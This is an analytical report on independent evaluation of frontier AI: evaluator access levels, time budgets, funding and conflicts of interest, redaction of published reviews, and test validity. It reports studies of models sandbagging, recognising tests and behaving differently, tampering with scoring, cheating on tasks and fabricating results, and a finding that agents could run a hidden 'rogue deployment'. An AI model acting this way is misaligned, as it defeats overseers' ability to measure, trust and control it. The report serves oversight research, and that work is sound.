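The authors match their levels to the three standards of "appropriate" conduct in the Code of Practice, equating AL1 with "best practice", AL2 with "the state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" methods. They consider AL1 the least that a company signing the Code must provide. They argue partly that the Code already requires developers to give evaluators a version with few safeguards, and its chain of thought, after release, so sharing the same things before release should cost about as much and carry similar risks. Their mapping is sensible, but it is only one reading of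 the Code, which gives 20 business days as an example, not a rule.

The scheme is also inconsistent about time. Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 evaluators will have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet their table gives AL1 the same minimum time as AL2. In practice, AL2 therefore differs from AL1 mainly in model access, especially fine-tuning. Contracts should mention fine-tuning by name, because this scheme classifies it as grey-box access while other researchers classify it as white-box.

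### How access changed during 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators mostly had black-box access, were given information they often couldn't verify, and had days instead of weeks to do their work. The researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model, and none who had been given more than 20 business days.

That picture is now out of date for a few evaluators. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic, and Apollo Research has four months inside OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their internal models to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*. This access let METR study a question no one could have answered by querying a public chatbot. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",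 a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Evaluators' information and time have improved more than their access to models. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was still close to AL1, and Apollo's published terms don't clearly include access to the model's internal activity. Goodfire's interpretability research at OpenAI probably requires such access.

Evaluators who get more information still need to check it. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An evaluator who receives only transcripts could therefore believe a false account of what an agent did, so evaluators also need records that the agents can't alter.

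### Evidence that access changes the conclusion

The classic case for deeper access is Casper, Ezell and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside evaluators of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read a few documents. Casper and colleagues pointed out that nobody can try more than a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, so finding no failure doesn't show that there is none. A black-box evaluator also can't study the model separately from its filters. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

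One of their examples is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An evaluator with black-box access can compare its answers to users who say they are liberal with its answers to users who say they are conservative. An evaluator with white-box access can also check whether the user's politics leave any trace in the model's internal activity. Finding no trace would be much stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics.

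The paper reviews existing research and contains no new experiment. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, whose work depends on access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents the case for black-box testing, which shows how a system behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. But it defends black-box access only as the necessary minimum and does not settle when evaluators need more, so the two papers are compatible. Later experiments help to show when they do.

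**Recovering hidden knowledge.** *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied 65 versions of a small open model from Meta. Researchers had tried to make each version forget hazardous biology, using one of eight methods. The paper then tested 11 ways to recover the knowledge. Five used only prompts, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

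The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice biology test. After the most successful of the eight methods, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompts raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering raised it to 66%. An evaluator with black-box access would have concluded the knowledge was gone, even though a short round of extra training could bring nearly all of it back.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompts on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

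How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If anyone can download the weights, 66% is the relevant figure, because criminals can fine-tune the model too. If the company keeps the weights secret and sells no fine-tuning, 66% probably overstates the current danger. The 28% figure may still understate it, because someone could find a better prompt. All 65 versions came from one small model, so a frontier model might behave differently.

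**Catching deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).** *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that UK AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five versions of a larger open model. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which proved that they could do better. The others did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify the versions that were sandbagging.

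The blue team first had 160 person-hours, or one working week for four people. It could read outputs, try prompts and examine internal activity, but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

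Fine-tuning on a single correct answer, however, restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. For a release decision, a model's true ability usually matters more than why it scored low earlier. The exercise therefore supports giving evaluators fine-tuning access, which is part of AL2. It gives weaker support for AL3, because examining internal activity worked better than reading outputs but also raised false alarms about the honest models' odd behavior.

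One blue team and a handful of models can't show how often evaluators would succeed. The red team also trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, so the chain of thought held no clues. Models that sandbag without being trained to might be easier to catch if they write out their plans, or harder if they adapt to the tests. Training may also restore full performance more easily in password-locked models than in these models.

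Apollo tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial frontier model, and found no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% in other models. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained the result.

Anthropic could investigate further because it had access to the model's internals. Its researchers found that activity associated with fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more, mainly by going along with harmful requests. It still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so recognising tests explained only part of the improvement.

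White-box access changed what the test scores meant. But the company selling the model did this work itself, so the public has to accept its account. An outside team with AL3 access could have checked it.

### The record on time

UK AISI received an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Charnock and colleagues say UK AISI and Apollo each had a week or less, although Anthropic's system card gives no starting date for Apollo. Anthropic acknowledges that both organisations sent their findings "on fairly short notice", and both called their findings preliminary.

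A week was enough for UK AISI to find that, in its scenarios, the model mentioned unprompted that it was in a test more often than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 did (16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% and 1.6%). But UK AISI had taken only initial steps to validate its findings about self-preservation and was still working to make its scenarios more realistic. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can find obvious problems with existing tests, but usually can't design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun what failed.

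METR had somewhat longer to evaluate OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. OpenAI reports that the work spanned 15 days and that it shared some of its internal results with METR. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. On one task that measured the speed of a program, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's warning that the setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also lacked information that it considered important for interpreting its results. Another two weeks of reading the same outputs might not have helped much, because a model can sandbag without its outputs revealing it. METR needed the model's internal reasoning, which it received for GPT-5.6 Sol a year later.

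Extra information is useless without time to read it. An evaluator who receives 3,000 pages of test records on Monday and must report on Friday will probably ignore most of them.

The length of an evaluation in days also means little without the size of the team. Two people working for 20 business days put in about 320 hours, and so do eight people working for one week. The larger team can run more tests at once, but it may still have to wait for one result before it can design the next test. Evaluators should therefore publish both the dates and the hours worked.

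Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wanted the European Commission's evaluations to last longer for complex or dangerous models, with a right to extend them. A similar rule would suit private evaluations. The default could be twenty business days, and evaluators could ask for more time when they found something they didn't understand.

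### What more runs can buy

Extra time lets evaluators repeat their tests, which reduces the part of the error that comes from chance. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can answer two-thirds of a certain kind of virology question. An evaluator asks 100 such questions once each, and the model gets 60 right. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.096, or about 10 percentage points

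The model's true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%, so the evaluator can't tell whether it is above the threshold. With 400 questions and the same score, the margin of error falls to about 5 points, and the evaluator can conclude that the rate is below the threshold. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Access to token probabilities can achieve something similar with the original 100 questions. Suppose the model picks the right answer 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60%, but any single answer is partly luck. The statistical variance for each question is 0.24, which has two parts:

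- 0.15 comes from luck in the model's choice of answer, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7.
- 0.09 comes from the choice of questions, since another set might contain more easy ones.

An evaluator who can see the probabilities reads the 90% and 30% directly, which removes the first part. The margin becomes 1.96 × √(0.09 / 100), or about 6 points, so the plausible range ends at 66%, just below the threshold. Without the probabilities, the evaluator could get a margin only slightly larger by asking each question ten times, but this would take 1,000 queries. Token probabilities can therefore partly compensate for having less time, as Charnock and colleagues argue.

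The method works best when the model gives a short answer straight away. An agent that programs for three hours has no single probability of success that evaluators can read, so they have to run more tasks. METR's estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon had a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which shows how uncertain such measurements can be. Repetition also can't correct a test that is wrong in the same way every time. If a model sandbags on all 400 questions, the evaluator will measure its score very precisely, but the score will be too low.

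### What deeper access costs

Each higher level of access exposes more of a company's secrets. Someone with enough token probabilities can work out details of a model's architecture, and someone with full internal access might reconstruct parts of the model. Details of the safety filters would help an attacker get past them. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry useful know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors.

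Outside attackers are a more concrete worry. Attackers stole a METR API key and used about $600,000 worth of free credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May 2026, hackers also carried out a sustained attack on METR's public systems. METR found no evidence that either group reached sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models. METR has since extended its monitoring and added spending alerts to its keys where it can (METR, 2026).

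Developers can fairly cite the theft as a reason for caution, since a stolen key to an unreleased helpful-only model could have led to much more harm. But METR guards unreleased models more closely. It limits which researchers can see their transcripts and restricts most logins to approved devices. Developers could require protections like these before granting deeper access, and smaller evaluators may need money to build them.

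Providing access also takes up the developer's staff time, because someone has to create accounts, find documents, answer questions and supervise the arrangement, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides negotiate less.

Finally, a long evaluation can delay a release. The developer can avoid this by handing over an early version, but that version may differ from the one it releases. Anthropic says it found no significant differences in the behaviour the evaluators studied between the versions of Sonnet 4.5 it shared and the final model, but the evaluators would have needed the final model to confirm this.

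### Ways to give access safely

**Controlled interfaces** keep the model on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends instructions through an API, and the servers run them and return the results. Casper and colleagues think a flexible interface could allow almost any white-box test without letting the evaluator copy the weights. The evaluator could develop the test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one.

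Such an interface is hard to design because some results would let the evaluator reconstruct the weights. The developer has to block requests for those results, but it could also block a harmless request whose results might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

The interface for AL2 is less of a problem because much of it already exists. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning and token probabilities through its API. Fine-tuning an unreleased model without filters is more sensitive than the fine-tuning offered to customers, but a vetted evaluator under contract is easier to trust than an unknown customer. Charnock and colleagues are probably right that the leading companies could provide AL2.

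**On-site work** suits material that is too sensitive to share through an API. Evaluators use the developer's computers in a secure room, so they don't need to take copies away. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, which suggests that outsiders can examine very dangerous technology under strict rules.

For documents that are too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-written summaries. Relying on these is riskier than reading the originals, because a summary can omit a crucial sentence. Evaluators should at least be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

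**Privacy-preserving computation** could protect both developers and evaluators. In a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, SecureBio could run its hidden questions on a developer's model without revealing them. But enclaves require everyone to be online at once. Like zero-knowledge proofs, they also aren't yet efficient enough for the largest models. In the meantime, developers can use interfaces and secure rooms.

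These tools protect secrets but don't give evaluators more time. Developers could give them more time without delaying a launch by providing checkpoints while training continues, as OpenAI did when METR tested early versions of o3. Evaluators could build and debug their tests on the checkpoints, then repeat the most important ones on the final model.

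## Who pays, who chooses and who controls publication

An evaluator with full access and months to work may still go easy on a developer that pays it, chose it or can block its report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and left the old system in place at others (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013).

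### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, a court ordered many of Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports or close a factory that polluted too much.

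The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A thorough audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees ($430 to $850 at the time), but a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. At that price, the auditor had probably skipped some of the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back on audits or stopped doing them because they couldn't make a profit from accurate reports.

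The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants for a new scheme, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Independent experts repeated the measurements from a random fifth of the visits, typically about six days later.
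- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

An auditor who invents a reading will usually put it just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, the researchers counted how many readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| Scheme | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Experts' readings just below the limit |
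|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pool and re-checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old scheme, auditors reported almost four times as many readings in this range as the experts did. The new scheme cut the gap from 54 percentage points to 25, but many false readings remained.

Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, organic pollution in their waste water averaged around 150 milligrams per litre, compared with around 300 at the other plants. Smoke particles averaged just under 200 parts per million, compared with more than 250 at the others, but both averages exceeded the limit of 150.

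In a second part of the experiment, the researchers raised the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations but didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment. If nobody acts on their reports, AI evaluators could likewise publish many more without changing what companies do.

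### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had qualifications, limits on how long they could serve one client, and a regulator that could strike them off. When the client chose and paid them, many still reported false numbers. A scheme that certified AI evaluators but left developers to hire them could easily fail in the same way.

Every plant in the new scheme got all four parts, so the experiment can't show which part helped most or whether a central fund would work without random assignment or re-checks.

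Re-checks would be harder in AI than for chimney emissions, which two teams can measure a week apart and compare with a legal limit. Teams that study the same model for signs of deception may reasonably disagree. An AI re-check could also cost nearly as much as the first evaluation, whereas re-checks in Gujarat added only about $180 per plant per year.

In AI, a developer could check an evaluator by planting a known flaw in a test model and seeing whether the evaluator reports it, much as UK AISI's red team did in its sandbagging exercise. Duflo and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for testing a cashier, in which someone secretly adds $20 to the till to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent for factories, asking some to pollute more, might be impractical.

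Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, auditors offered to audit more plants than the new scheme covered. There are far fewer frontier AI evaluators and most of them specialise, so a lottery across the whole field could waste effort by assigning SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, to test for scheming. A lottery could work within a specialty once it had several competent teams.

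Nonprofit AI evaluators also differ from the commercial auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and colleagues expected the reform to matter less at the state's largest plants, whose auditors were mostly nonprofit institutions that cared more about their reputations and needed the business less. METR is more like those institutions than like a firm selling reports for 10,000 rupees. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what could happen if AI auditing becomes a competitive commercial market than to how today's nonprofits behave.

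### How evaluators get their money

METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and wealthy individuals. It also receives some public money from UK AISI and from a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

The free model access METR accepts is still worth a lot, as the theft of about $600,000 in credits showed. METR uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew access could disrupt work unrelated to that company.

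SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment. This is safer than charging a fee with a generous profit, because the evaluator gains less from being invited back. Other evaluators work under ordinary contracts, as Accenture does for Anthropic.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe conflicts of interest that can arise when a company contracts an evaluator. A small evaluator may come to depend on repeat business from one company. Its staff may own shares they can't yet sell from an earlier job at a developer, or hope to work for a company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

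Refusing payment removes only some of this pressure. METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. It objected to relatively few redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is good editing, but readers can't tell whether METR would also have left out a flattering claim that was just as weak and minor.

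### Alternatives to payment by the developer

**A pooled fund** would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would move them to a different company after a set period. At 2025 spending levels, each of the top companies would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower figure would cover several AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more.

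The plan also includes a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. But the fund would start with voluntary contributions, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members. A company that disliked a report could stop paying. If a few companies supplied most of the money, the fund's managers might hesitate to appoint an evaluator those companies feared.

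**A levy** would solve the problem of companies leaving a voluntary fund. Duflo and colleagues proposed that Gujarat's regulator charge factories for their audits and treat failure to pay as an offence. The factories would still pay but would lose their power over the auditors. An AI levy would need a law, so it would take longer to set up than a voluntary fund.

A pool or a levy also has to secure access for the evaluators it funds. A factory inspector can take a sample at the outlet pipe, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model until the developer provides it, so a developer could block the fund's choice by refusing access. Companies that pay in should therefore have to accept any qualified evaluator the fund appoints, unless they can show a specific problem such as poor security or a stake in a competitor.

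Insurers have reason to want accurate evaluations because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible outside assessments. They accept that this is harder for AI than for cars, since one failure could cause damage around the world, and they want laws that make clear who is liable. Even then, an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. It would have a good financial reason to care about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less reason to distinguish a disaster that costs ten times the limit from one that costs a thousand times the limit.

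With **public funding**, the developer doesn't pay the evaluator, and a government can also choose the evaluator, as the European Commission does for its own evaluations. But governments have their own interests, including the success of their national AI companies, and their priorities can change after an election.

**Donations** have worked well for METR, which raised more in six months than a top company would pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund in a year. But they are a poor basis for a whole industry of evaluators, because donors can lose interest and may favour the few groups they already know. Donations also leave the choice of evaluator with the developer, which can pick the most lenient one even if it doesn't pay for the evaluation.

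A levy, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat and would suit routine evaluations. Donations would still be useful for work the body might not support, such as new methods or studies that criticise the body.

### What published reports left out

Developers can also influence a report after the evaluation through their rights over publication. METR's reports are the best record of how companies have used these rights, because METR usually describes them.

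Some of the redactions were minor. In an online discussion of METR's GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, a METR employee, listed what was missing: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. The omissions did not affect METR's conclusions. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages of Anthropic's sabotage report that the public version left out.

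For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use, but none had the right to approve the final public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. METR said that, beyond what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

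That assurance had two gaps. METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to the risk, so several interesting details were removed without a note. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether any companies started besides the four that finished.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a company can have extensive rights over a review's publication and make little use of them. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments, none of them to their conclusions.

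METR published a more critical review in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Because Anthropic planned to change the report, METR published one review of the original text and another that anticipated the changes. It recommended the first to readers. This kept the original criticism on the record even if Anthropic fixed the problems.

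The same case shows why a list of redactions can be incomplete, because a company can publish a report with no blacked-out passages and still withhold most of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask for comment on any specific redaction, but its report relied heavily on evidence it only summarised, namely internal tests, monitoring and the survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

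The heaviest redactions were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR measurements of its training progress, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with staff. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but had trouble describing some redactions without revealing what they covered.

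### What a reader can still conclude

METR's main conclusion in November was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers can partly check this because METR published an estimate based on test scores, with its margin of error. They have much less evidence about whether the speed-up will continue. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

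That gap is serious because METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information. Readers without those details can't tell whether another week of investigation would have changed it again. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Trusting an evaluator's judgement is different from trusting its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on the difficult questions. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, adds that published evidence lets outsiders see which evaluators do good work and makes it harder for a company to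 get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's safety practices, and says they do this mainly through what their competitors publish. Anthropic's reason for its redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Both points can be right, since they concern different evidence. A description of how a company caught a misbehaving agent would mostly help others be safer, so Anthropic's reason is weaker for a report on monitoring than for a report on the speed of research, which could show others how to train faster.

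When the evidence is missing, readers can also consider whether the conclusion suited the company. If the company could have cut the evidence, a harsh verdict is more believable and a reassuring one is less so. The criticism in METR's May review was plainly unwelcome. The November finding, that Anthropic's research was speeding up, is harder to classify. It was awkward because the company's chief executive had just called for slower progress, but NDTV reported that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster research.

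Readers can sometimes use other evidence to make up for a gap. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk even though it found the company's argument inadequate. It did so partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. Readers could check the second reason themselves.

### Which disclosure rules help most

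The most useful rule is for a report to state, for each main conclusion, whether it depends on evidence that readers can't see. METR's November table largely does this. A single statement about the whole report is less helpful because readers can't tell which conclusions to doubt.

Evaluators should also list every removal, at least by type and number, including those they consider unimportant. For example, they could write that the company removed eleven passages, nine about computing power and two about staff. That would reveal no secrets, and readers could ask why so many of the removals concerned computing power. The list should also cover evidence that the company summarised but never published, since that was the larger gap in the report METR reviewed in May.

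The evaluator and the company could prevent silent exits by announcing an evaluation when it starts, so that readers would know to ask what had happened if no report followed. Some companies might refuse to join a pilot on those terms, which is presumably why METR let participants exit silently. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but it would be a bad rule for an evaluation that a company cites as proof of safety.

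Disclosure rules work better when the company's right to redact is narrow. In November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Under the October terms for METR's embedded team, it can redact only limited areas, such as customer data and some architecture details, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. None of these areas obviously includes "information that could speed up a competitor". The next report on Anthropic's pace of research will therefore be a good test of whether the narrower terms give readers more evidence.

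Redactions could also expire. A training method that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year, and the company could then release the redacted passage or explain why it is still sensitive. For evidence that must stay secret longer, a second team could read the unredacted report and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

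## Whether the test measured what it claims

An evaluator with good access and freedom to publish can report a score honestly, but the score may not mean what readers think it means. Even a second team that read every redacted passage of the report could reach the wrong conclusion if the test was bad.

### Validity

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. In its July 2026 guidance on automated tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates construct validity (whether the tasks measure the intended ability) from external validity (whether the results hold under real conditions).

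METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol raises both problems. METR gave the model software tasks, then judged whether it could automate AI research. If the model passes by finding loopholes in the scoring, the tasks partly measure its skill at finding loopholes, which weakens construct validity. Even if it passes honestly, external validity is in doubt, because an automatically scored programming task is much better defined than a research project where nobody knows the right answer.

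An average score can also hide how a model fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same tasks every time or different ones on each run. It reports that across 14 frontier models tested, reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. The difference matters for safety because a criminal who can keep trying needs a model to succeed only once, while a company that uses a model to monitor other agents needs it to work nearly every time.

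### How scores go wrong

Poor prompts can lead evaluators to underestimate a model, and so can the server it runs on. The Network warns that a compressed copy of the model or faulty settings can degrade its performance without any obvious sign. It advises evaluators to compare an early batch of results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

The Network also says that tuning prompts on the questions used for scoring is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. But scoring on fewer questions makes the score less precise. If a model gets 60% of the questions right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when an evaluator scores it on 100 questions, and about 19 when the evaluator keeps only 25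 of them for the final score.

A model can also contaminate a test by looking up the answers online while taking it. CAISI's draft guidance therefore treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Turning off access prevents these lookups but makes the test less realistic, since many agents can search the web in normal use.

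Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only because it is being tested. Apollo Research couldn't rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves the problem, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

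### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was the main problem when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It therefore had to decide how to count the cheating attempts, and the result depended heavily on that choice:

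| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

A made-up example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model makes five attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator leaves out the three attempts with cheating, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only two attempts.

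None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding it would be fair if models cheated at random, but they may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest. Excluding these attempts also left METR with so little data on long tasks that the top of the range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because METR may have missed some cheating and counted it as success.

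METR's tasks were also too short for the best models. Only five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Estimates far above 16 hours depend on a few tasks and the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost every task. METR was therefore right not to offer a firm estimate.

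Instead, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. This is weaker evidence, because extrapolating from a trend would miss a model that departs from it, and cheating can distort other benchmarks too. On the day METR published its report, OpenAI announced a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, up from 88.0 for GPT-5.5. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, also reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. A few undetected cheats could account for the 0.8-point lead.

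Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive because people have to complete each one to establish how long it takes. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. New tasks may also not stay useful for long. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* quotes one of the people behind MirrorCode, a set of tasks made with the research group Epoch, as saying that models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

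### What evaluators should report

Reporting rules can make it harder for an evaluator to publish only the most convenient of three estimates, though they couldn't have given METR a reliable number. Five recent documents address selective reporting.

The first is the Network's guidance, which builds partly on CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) published the draft in January 2026 and described it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST is separately preparing a general testing standard, outlined in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Finally, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results and flags what is missing.

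| Document | What to report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| International Network's guidance | Purpose, model version, settings, changes during elicitation, safeguards, uncertainty, signs that the model recognised the test | Nobody assigned, but full logs would help outside reviewers |
| CAISI's draft guidance | Margins of error, claims no broader than the test supports, ideally transcripts | Nobody assigned; voluntary |
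| NIST's outline of a testing standard | No fixed list | Nobody yet |
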